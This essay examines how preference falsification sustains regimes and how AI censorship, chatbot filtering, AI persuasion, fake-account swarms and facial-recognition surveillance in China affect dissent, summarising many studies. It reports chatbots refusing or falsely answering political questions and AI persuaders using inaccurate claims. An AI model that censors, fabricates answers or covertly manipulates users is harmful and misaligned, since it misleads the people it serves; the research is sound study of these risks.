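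People also pay more attention to some rioters than to others. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 people out of 100 are rioting, which isn't enough for someone with a threshold of 50%. But suppose he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and he counts each friend twice. His count is then 63 rioters out of 120 people, or 52.5%, so he joins.

### Stopping whoever would go first

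The police can prevent a riot in the first crowd by deterring one person, even though the other 99 would riot if enough others did. If they want a margin of safety, they can arrest the five people with the lowest thresholds. The next person would join only after seeing five others riot, so the remaining 95 stay peaceful. An onlooker might conclude that they are content, and each of them might conclude the same about the rest.

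This makes monitoring much more powerful than one would guess from the number of arrests. People with low thresholds are often the easiest to identify, because many have protested before. The Moscow police who arrested past protesters ahead of public holidays were in effect targeting these people. With AI, police could search a whole population for likely first movers and warn each of them personally. A government can also manipulate what everyone else sees, by hiding protests or fabricating a consensus online.

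But the arrests don't change the thresholds of the other 95 people. If five visitors from another town start a protest in the same square, the person with a threshold of 5 joins them, then the person with a threshold of 6, and soon everyone is protesting. So a government that relies on stopping the first protesters has to succeed almost every time.

Macy and Evtushenko give a further reason to doubt that it can. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, whereas real people sometimes act on impulse. When Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds of 100 with his bell curve of thresholds and no impulsiveness, only about a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everybody. When they added a little randomness to each decision, nearly all the riots spread that far within 25 rounds. With 1,000 people, it took 10 rounds. Somebody in a big crowd was always likely to act early and bridge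 the gap in thresholds, but in groups of ten the outcome remained very hard to predict.

If this is right, a large country is harder to keep quiet than a small group of officials. But the simulation includes no police, so an impulsive protester stays visible long enough to influence others and can calm down without going to prison. If police could find and remove him within minutes, others would have much less time to follow him.

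### Enforcing a rule that nobody likes

Ordinary people often help enforce conformity. In his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech dissident Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan. He displays it because his employer sent it and he could get into trouble if he didn't. His customers hardly notice it, since similar signs hang everywhere, but each sign makes a window without one more conspicuous. Havel expects that if the greengrocer took the sign down, he would lose his position, and that most of the people who punished him would do so because they feared losing theirs.

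The greengrocer's compliance is easier to explain than why anyone would press a neighbour to obey a rule that both of them dislike. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, suggest that people do this to look sincere. True believers despise those who merely go along, so someone who is pretending worries that others will see through her. Criticising someone else is an easy way to seem genuine, but it adds to the pressure that made her pretend.

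Centola and his co-authors built a computer model of a population with a few true believers, who always obey the rule, and a large majority of disbelievers. A disbeliever obeys if:

(neighbours pressing for obedience − neighbours pressing against it) ÷ all neighbours > strength of the disbeliever's conviction

Under somewhat stronger pressure, a disbeliever also starts to press others to obey. This requires more pressure because enforcing a rule takes more effort than following it.

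Suppose each disbeliever's conviction has a strength of 0.2. If everyone can see 1,000 others, ten of whom are zealots, the pressure is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, and all the disbelievers ignore the rule. If each person sees only four neighbours, a single zealot among them exerts a pressure of 0.25, which is enough to make a disbeliever obey. If she also starts enforcing the rule, her other neighbours come under the same pressure, and the rule can spread through a population in which most people oppose it.

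In the simulations, too, support for a very unpopular rule never took off when everybody could see everybody else, but it could when people saw only their immediate neighbours. Adding true believers or links between distant parts of the population made it less likely to take off. Believers in the model enforce the rule only when they are dissatisfied with how well others obey it, so those surrounded by other believers may not enforce it. Distant links can connect people to others who ignore the rule, which weakens the pressure from their neighbours.

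Macy concludes that such a trap can form without a dictator. The result also suggests that a dictator who wants people to police one another should keep them in small, separate circles. Centola and colleagues concede that a simulation is a kind of fairy tale, though more logically consistent than most, but they also cite real cases of people misjudging what others think. In the late 1960s, for example, white Americans greatly exaggerated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

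Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) looked for this behaviour in the laboratory in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*. In one experiment, people tasted three samples of wine from the same bottle, one of them spoiled with vinegar. Planted tasters praised the spoiled sample, and about half of the participants went along with them, according to The Christian Post's *Going Along With Popular Opinion*. Those participants then publicly criticised a lone taster who disagreed with the group. People who had praised a worthless academic text to fit in behaved similarly.

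A further experiment found that observers took such critics to be sincere. *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, by Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, summarises the argument that this trust is misplaced, because people who enforce a norm are more likely than bystanders to have broken it in private.

These participants were among strangers and had little to lose, so their behavior shows that people will enforce a false opinion even without a serious threat. The experiments can't show how much of the informing in a dictatorship comes from this motive rather than from orders, rewards or grudges. Automated monitoring could strengthen the motive, because citizens who know that a system logs every report have a new way to prove their loyalty.

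### The spiral of silence

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a similar process in democracies. In her 1970s theory of the spiral of silence, people fear isolation and constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their opinion is losing ground speak up less, so their side looks weaker than it is, and still more of them fall silent. In one test, she asked people whether they would discuss a controversial subject with a stranger on a long train journey.

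The effect exists but is small. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.1 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. If half of all people feel they are in the majority and half of all people speak up, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of those who don't. This difference is much too small to make a minority disappear from view in one step.

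Sunstein (2016), in *Social Influences on Policy Preferences*, found that learning what most people thought of a policy could considerably shift participants' own support for it. Participants who already held firm views did not shift toward the majority, and might even move away from it.

A weak average effect could still matter in a crowd like Granovetter's, where one person's hesitation decides the outcome, but few real crowds depend so much on one person. Most of these studies also asked people in fairly free countries what they would say in a hypothetical situation. The correlation may be higher where people can lose their jobs for speaking, but it would then be hard to distinguish fear of isolation from fear of the employer.

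### How well the models predict

Thresholds are very hard to observe before people act, as Granovetter acknowledges. He reports one serious attempt, by David Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages began using contraception. Dozier inferred the women's thresholds in 18 villages from the order in which they had started, linked these to the women's characteristics, and used the result to predict what had happened in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. Dozier also couldn't have measured some of the characteristics in advance. A would-be dissident's threshold is even harder to measure, because she has good reason to hide it and may not know it herself.

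Laboratory experiments partly avoid this problem, because the experimenter controls what participants privately prefer. In *Living a Lie*, Duffy and Lafky (2018) had people play a game that rewarded them both for following their own preference and for matching other people. Participants kept following the old majority even after most of them held the former minority view, because the members of the new majority weren't aware of one another. This supports the central idea in Kuran's model, but it doesn't show which countries are close to an upheaval.

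Revolutions are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Kuran describes how Marxist historians point to the strikes before the Russian Revolution of 1917 and overlook that strikes had been far more common a decade earlier. People who lived through a revolution also exaggerate how early they turned against the old government.

Kuran's theory is open to a similar complaint, because it can explain either outcome after the fact. If a regime collapses, opposition was widespread but hidden, and if a decade passes quietly, thresholds were slightly too high. Testing the theory requires independent evidence of what people privately think. Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017) obtained some in Russia by asking people how many politicians on a list they supported, but not which ones. They estimated that about 80% of Russians really supported Vladimir Putin in early 2015, less than 10 percentage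 points below what ordinary polls showed, so a government's apparent popularity can be mostly real.

Better measurement of hidden opposition might also affect whether a revolution happens. Kuran points out that announcing that a country is close to revolution could start one or prompt the government to prevent it. If AI gave a government a good private estimate of hidden opposition, the government could act while its opponents still believed they were alone. But some of the government's data would also be unreliable, because it would include falsified preferences.

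### When an objection stops occurring to people

Kuran's 1989 model takes private opinions as given, but in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he argues that they eventually follow public ones, because people learn much of what they think from what they hear. Living Economics, a teaching site, gives the example of somebody who has never heard anyone say that women should have the same education as men, or that caste is unjust. She may never think of the objection that her grandparents held but kept to themselves.

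In the earlier example, the engineer who entirely opposed the government would join the opposition once it passed 20%. Even without threats from the police, a daughter who grows up with evenly balanced views would wait for 50%, and a granddaughter who sincerely supports the government would wait for 80%.

The twentieth century gives only limited support for this. Communist governments controlled what people could publish for decades and still mostly failed to persuade them, as Caplan argues. But they never fully controlled what people heard. Many East Germans regularly watched West German television, and parents could tell their children things at home that they would never say at work. A fairer test of the claim would be a country where the objection had also disappeared from private conversation. If five visitors started a protest in the square there, nobody would join them, even with no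 police present.

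## How AI can narrow what people read and think

AI could make an objection unfamiliar to most people in two ways. A government or company can deliberately control what people read by deleting posts, restricting chatbots' answers or filling a debate with fake supporters. People's views might also converge without anyone intending it, because hundreds of millions of them now ask a few similar models for ideas and wording. The evidence that deliberate control happens is much stronger than the evidence for unintended convergence, though it is often unclear how many people change their minds because of deliberate control.

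### How AI censorship works in China

In September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law, describes a WeChat user who then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. The colleague had no reason to think he had missed anything, whereas someone who sees a critic punished at least learns that there was a criticism.

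The Chinese government leaves most online censorship to companies. They must monitor their own platforms and remove forbidden material, and the internet regulator can fine them or shut them down if they don't. At first, people read the posts, but by 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for people to check alone, and platforms such as WeChat and Weibo had turned to AI that scans text, photos and videos as users post them. According to Law, the software removes or blocks some material and flags the rest for human reviewers, who make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Reviewers are still needed partly because users keep inventing puns and code words, and because repression leaves the software with few examples of dissent to learn from. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has made the whole system much cheaper.

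Chatbots are harder to censor than posts, because a company can't know in advance everything a model might generate. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu describe the rules China introduced for chatbots in August 2023. A chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data, and must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal answers. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia.

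Training can't reliably stop a model from discussing a subject, so companies add separate filters. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and intercepted the data that came back. Some filters rejected the question before the model could answer. Others acted when the chatbot searched the web or after it had begun to reply. The filters on questions were very consistent, but those on answers were less so. In some cases the model did not refuse, and a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it.

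### What chatbots refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu asked nine chatbots 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive topics, so it doesn't simply reflect weaker technology. The least restrictive Chinese model was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish the cause.

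False answers may do more harm than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows there is something to look up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who called for an end to one-party rule, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate. The rate for the American models was 6% to 10%, so some of DeepSeek's errors were probably ordinary mistakes.

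A company might also train its chatbot to avoid politics altogether. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how often Chinese and American models refuse political and non-political requests. The Chinese models seemed to treat political requests more harshly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evidence was clearer that they were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign country, which looks more like protecting one government than avoiding controversy.

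American chatbots can also reflect a government's views. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. It also found that, across many countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of state media in training data. Fortune (2026) reports that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

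The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, point out that there is still little evidence on how models' political bias varies by language. But if the explanation is right, a government can influence a foreign chatbot without any power over the company that makes it, just by publishing a great deal and silencing the newspapers that would have published something else.

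### Fake crowds

A government can also discourage open opposition by adding fake supporters to a forum, without deleting critics' posts or threatening anyone. The engineer in the earlier example joins the opposition once more than 20% of people openly oppose the government. On a forum where 300 of the 1,000 members do so, she would speak up. If the government adds 600 fake members who praise it, the opposition's share falls to 300 out of 1,600, or just under 19%, and she keeps quiet.

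Older fake accounts tended to post the same message at the same time, which made them fairly easy to catch. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that would each keep a consistent identity and remember past conversations. They would pursue a common goal while writing in different styles, adjust to people's reactions and need little human supervision.

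Parts of this already exist. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. Schroeder and colleagues forecast more alarming harms, which they say depend on how platforms and governments respond. They expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in wording, and convince rival communities that they agree with each other.

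The best-known earlier campaign gives some reason for doubt. When Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter during the 2016 US election, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human staff limited what the agency could do, and that AI removes this limit. AI does remove the limit on the number and quality of posts, but writing more won't help much if nearly all of them reach the same 1% of users. A swarm would also have to get real people in other communities to listen, which is harder to automate than writing.

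### Persuasion in conversation

The best evidence that AI can change opinions comes from one-to-one conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

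| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

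The human debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win £1,000, yet none was reliably better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

AI seems to persuade people better than debaters do by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

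But most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In a fourth experiment, AI had been about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity, but after four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

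An effect of 1.9 points from one short chat is still remarkable. But the participants were paid volunteers, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes listening to a government chatbot argue about policy. The greater danger may be a chatbot that people already use every day for other things and whose owner decides which positions it argues for. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of many such conversations add up.

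### When different models give the same answer

Views could also narrow even if every company tried to be neutral. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and scored how similar the answers were. A score of 1 means the embeddings match.

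For 79% of the questions, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself," though both come from the Chinese company Alibaba. But China's DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o also shared phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

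Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express quite different ideas, but they still score about 0.7 because both are short metaphors about time. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, so a score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the average of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated questions. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but less than the raw scores suggest.

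In the original paper's main example, a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers of 25 models fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the content of answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The description of two groups was therefore misleading, but the answers were even more concentrated than it implied.

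Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The most effective instructions to avoid the obvious reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas. More importantly, neither team has a reliable measure of how varied people's own answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many in a group of a hundred human writers might do the same.

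### Writing with AI suggestions

Similar answers from chatbots affect people only if people use them. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but these stories also resembled each other more than those written without AI ideas.

Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023) found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions produced essays that were more alike than those of people who wrote alone. An earlier model without this training had no such effect. Most of the reduction in variety came from the model's sentences, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied. The similarity of the essays therefore doesn't show that the writers had started to think alike.

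Unlike those two experiments, a study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) measured opinions. They asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that they had secretly set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. This is good evidence that a slanted assistant can shift opinions for at least a few minutes, though the survey came too soon to show whether the change lasted. The study is weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant that favours tired metaphors but doesn't take sides.

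### The lock-in hypothesis

A small effect might grow if AI companies trained new models on what people wrote after using the old ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from users who have become more confident. Lock-in here means that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge, even if it is false.

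Their mathematical model has one AI and many users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Users make their own observations and tell the AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The group ends up with a false belief if:

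number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving another's belief the same weight as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the recycled confidence quadruples each time it goes around the loop. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so they soon make no difference. If trust is only 0.05 in each direction, the product is 0.25, so the recycled confidence dies away and the users find the truth.

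A chatbot with 100 million users does not necessarily exceed this threshold, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI's trust in all of its users adds up to 1, the number of users cancels out, and a false belief takes hold only if users trust the AI more than their own judgement. Some people may trust it that much on medical questions, but probably fewer do on abortion or immigration. The users in the model also never talk to each other or discover that the AI has been learning from them.

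Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions on four topics, including population decline. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised everyone's views. On every topic, their opinions converged near one extreme or the other. This is fairly weak evidence about real people, because the same model simulated all 100 and had instructions about how much to trust the authority.

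The real-world test used nearly 840,000 chatbot conversations over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts users mentioned, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. A separate analysis of heavy users also pointed downwards on all six measures of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

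People may also bring different tasks to a new version. Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence. Even if the updates did cause the change, the study measured which subjects people brought up, not what they thought about them. Two users who both ask about abortion add little variety to the data, even if they disagree about it completely.

Research has therefore not shown that less varied text means less varied opinion. The *Artificial Hivemind* study examined models' wording and ideas, the story and essay experiments examined people's writing, and the chatbot data covered people's choice of subjects. Only the persuasion and slanted-assistant experiments measured opinions directly, and in those someone had told the AI which side to take. A proper test would give a randomly chosen group an ordinary chatbot for a year, then compare how much its members disagreed with one another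 with how much people in a group without the chatbot did. Similar text could still matter in the longer run, because children learn partly from what they read, but a one-year test couldn't settle that.

### What could keep opinions varied

Most people don't get all their information from one chatbot, and a slanted answer does less damage if the user also reads a different account. In a 2018 survey of about 2,000 British internet users, Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank found that people who were interested in politics or used a variety of media were less likely to be in an echo chamber.

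Checking one source against another works only if the sources are independent. If a person's search engine, news app and chatbot all rely on the same model, they may share errors and omissions that comparing them won't reveal. Checking also works much less well in China, where rules restrict chatbots in addition to existing controls on websites and messages.

Developers can also build models that represent more than one view, which researchers call pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes several ways to do this. If a user asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a model could set out the full range of reasonable answers. It could argue from a perspective the user chose, such as a shopkeeper's. Or it could vary its answers to match a population, so that if 60% of residents wanted the ban, it would favour the ban 60% of the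 time.

All of these have drawbacks. Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a user who always picks her own perspective may never see another. Matching the views of a population works badly under a repressive government, because the model would learn the opinions people express in public and repeat their preference falsification.

Current training methods also narrow the range of answers chatbots give. Developers commonly train chatbots with reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers and found that reward models matched people's judgements less well where people disagreed with each other. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one higher, training will push the chatbot towards that one.

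Better reward models could reduce this problem in any country whose developers want to fix it. A Chinese developer could use the same methods to get more varied poems and slogans, but it couldn't legally offer the full range of views on whether Taiwan should be independent.

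## Whether AI surveillance reduces dissent, and where it fails

A government that can find objectors, penalise them and control what people read should face fewer protests. China is the best place to test this because its local police forces bought facial recognition at different times and in different amounts, so researchers can compare areas with more and less of it.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

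In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database of news reports to count 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as boycott threats. The researchers also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police or other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition software.

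When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the countryside around it) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with more unrest therefore end up with more AI, so simply comparing places could make AI look like a cause of unrest even if it prevented some.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem with the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't choose. They predicted unrest in each prefecture from 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Leaving out the adjustments for place and time, their main result is:

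unrest = 0.92 × conducive conditions − 0.01 × AI stock − 0.23 × (conducive conditions × AI stock)

All quantities here are in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, conditions one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raise unrest by 0.92. If the stock is one standard deviation higher, the same conditions raise it by only 0.69 (0.92 − 0.23), a quarter less. The published coefficients imply that a larger stock of AI and cameras together reduced the effect by about 60%, which the paper rounds to half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

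The middle term is almost zero, so in average conditions a prefecture with more AI had about as much unrest as one with less. Taken literally, the formula implies that AI increases unrest when conditions are unfavourable, though this increase isn't statistically significant. This is better evidence that AI lowered the peaks of unrest than that it reduced the total.

Although the weather is random, the amount of AI isn't, so prefectures whose police bought a lot of it may differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested some of these. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern, well-run local government. Past unrest had no clear effect either, which counts against the idea that people were still frightened by an earlier crackdown. But police who buy a lot of AI might also recruit more informers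 or pressure local journalists, which wouldn't appear in the contracts. If journalists stopped reporting protests, the count would fall even if the protests continued.

The researchers reply that China doesn't usually censor news of local unrest and that their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

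Police hiring also fell in the year after a department bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These figures are some of the first systematic evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs for political control. In Xinjiang, however, automatic flags seem to have created more work for officials.

### More arrests and less welfare

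China's older Golden Shield programme gives some idea of what local governments do with better information. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the problem of a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy. Such a ruler has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example by paying for welfare, so that the mildly unhappy don't join the committed. If surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, the ruler can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

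Xu tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places that got a new system with changes elsewhere over the same period. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005. This phase was mostly population databases, internet monitoring and identity scanners in places like hotels and railway stations. Security spending in these prefectures then grew by 3.6% to 11.6% more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method.

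The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each pilot county then took on average about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than it otherwise would have, or about 60 more a year in total. The average county took only 0.13 a year, so the number nearly doubled. Local governments with the first-phase systems also increased welfare spending by less than others did.

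Xu assumes that the two groups of places would have changed in parallel without the new systems. This is fairly convincing for prisoner numbers, which had moved almost together in pilot and other counties before the last and largest group of cameras arrived. It is less convincing for security spending. Xu identified the early finishers from awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave for excellent work, and police departments keen enough to win an award might have raised their budgets anyway. Cotton output was also about 12% lower in pilot counties than the comparison predicted. Xu treats crop output as a sign of how much a government spends on farming, but perhaps these counties were urbanising faster.

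More importantly, Xu measured arrests, not dissent. The police may have caught a larger share of critics, or there may have been more critics to catch. By 2017 pilot counties were arresting no more people than the others. This could mean that the police had already jailed most dissidents or that dissidents had learned to hide, and Xu's data can't show which. Xu (2022) reports more direct evidence in the abstract of a later talk. Experiments, a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 Tianjin explosion all indicated that surveillance deters people from taking part in politics.

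Governments elsewhere seem to think the technology works. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of unrest, but they didn't buy more of other advanced technologies. Their surveillance purchases hadn't been rising beforehand, so the unrest probably prompted the purchases.

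This shows what governments buy when they are worried, but not whether it helps them. Their political institutions also tended to weaken around the time of the purchases. If protests later declined in one of these countries, it would be hard to say whether the cameras or the weaker courts and newspapers were responsible.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

The police can't investigate everybody, so software that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. A low cut-off flags many innocent people or harmless messages as threats (false positives), while a high one misses real threats (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they think it permanently limits what AI can do for a dictator.

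Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 threats, and the police have software that correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the threats, along with 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999 innocents. Only about 1% of the people it flags are threats.

This arithmetic depends on the software's accuracy as well as on how rare threats are, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change it. If the software were 99.99% accurate, it would flag only about 100 innocent people, and half of its flags would be right. The police could also run a second check on everyone the software flags.

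| Checks, each 99% accurate overall | Threats flagged | Innocents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent checks | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three independent checks | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two checks, where a tenth of the first one's false positives always fool the second | 98 | 1,090 | 8% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the two above it. An innocent man may phone his dissident cousin every week and travel with him at New Year, and both checks may flag him for it, especially if they use the same records. An officer who talks to him is likely to make different mistakes from the software, but officers are slow. If each officer can look into five people a day, the 10,098 flags from the first check will take about 2,000 working days of officer time.

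It's also hard to know how accurate such software is. A bank that misses a fraud usually finds out when the customer complains, but police who detain someone before a protest never learn whether he would have gone. Lower-level officials may also distort the record. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to hide alerts when their superiors want to hear that all is calm, and to exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance.

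Much of this difficulty goes away when the police already know whom they want. Matching a face in a crowd to a photograph on file is far easier than predicting which of a million strangers will cause trouble. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters used masks, umbrellas and lasers against the cameras, but an online article in the Journal of Democracy mentions reports that police still used AI identification to help arrest people. The calibration dilemma is therefore mostly a problem for prediction, which a government doesn't need in order to do a lot of damage to known critics.

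### Why inaccurate punishment can still deter

A police chief cares how many of the flags are right. Somebody deciding whether to criticise the government has more reason to care how much riskier it is than keeping quiet:

deterrent = (chance of punishment for objecting − chance of punishment for complying) × size of penalty

With the single 99% check, an objector has a 99% chance of being flagged and everyone else has a 1% chance. If the police fine each flagged person $100, objecting raises a person's expected fine from $1 to $99, an increase of $98. With perfect software, the increase would be $100. Software can therefore deter people from objecting almost as well as perfect software does, even if 99% of the people it flags are not objectors.

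People who are wrongly fined still have a grievance, and this could matter a great deal if the penalty were harsher. Jailing 9,999 innocent people in a city of a million would affect a large share of its families. Surveillance also deters less if complying offers little protection. The risk scores in Xinjiang counted people's age and ethnicity against them, and nobody can change those by behaving well. If half of the innocent people in some group are flagged anyway, objecting raises their expected fine by only 0.49 × $100 = $49.

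Xu cites research finding that targeted repression deters people better than indiscriminate repression, which can provoke a mass backlash. But indiscriminate repression can still be very frightening. Stalin's police arrested huge numbers of loyal citizens, and his rule was extremely secure. People who have seen a neighbour disappear for no reason may conclude that obedience is pointless, or that they must be even more careful. Which reaction is more common probably depends on whether they think anyone else would join them in resisting.

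### The panopticon bluff

Citizens can't see how often surveillance software makes mistakes, so a government can gain by exaggerating what the software can do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Bentham's prison design. They argue that the resulting calm is fragile because it depends on preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, and could end once people see the system fail.

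Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that the police catch half of all critical posts or only 5% of them. She posts three criticisms and nothing happens. The chance of three misses is 12.5% if the police catch half and about 86% if they catch 5%. Her estimate of the chance that they catch half should therefore fall from 50% to about 13%. Her friends may learn the same thing from her experience.

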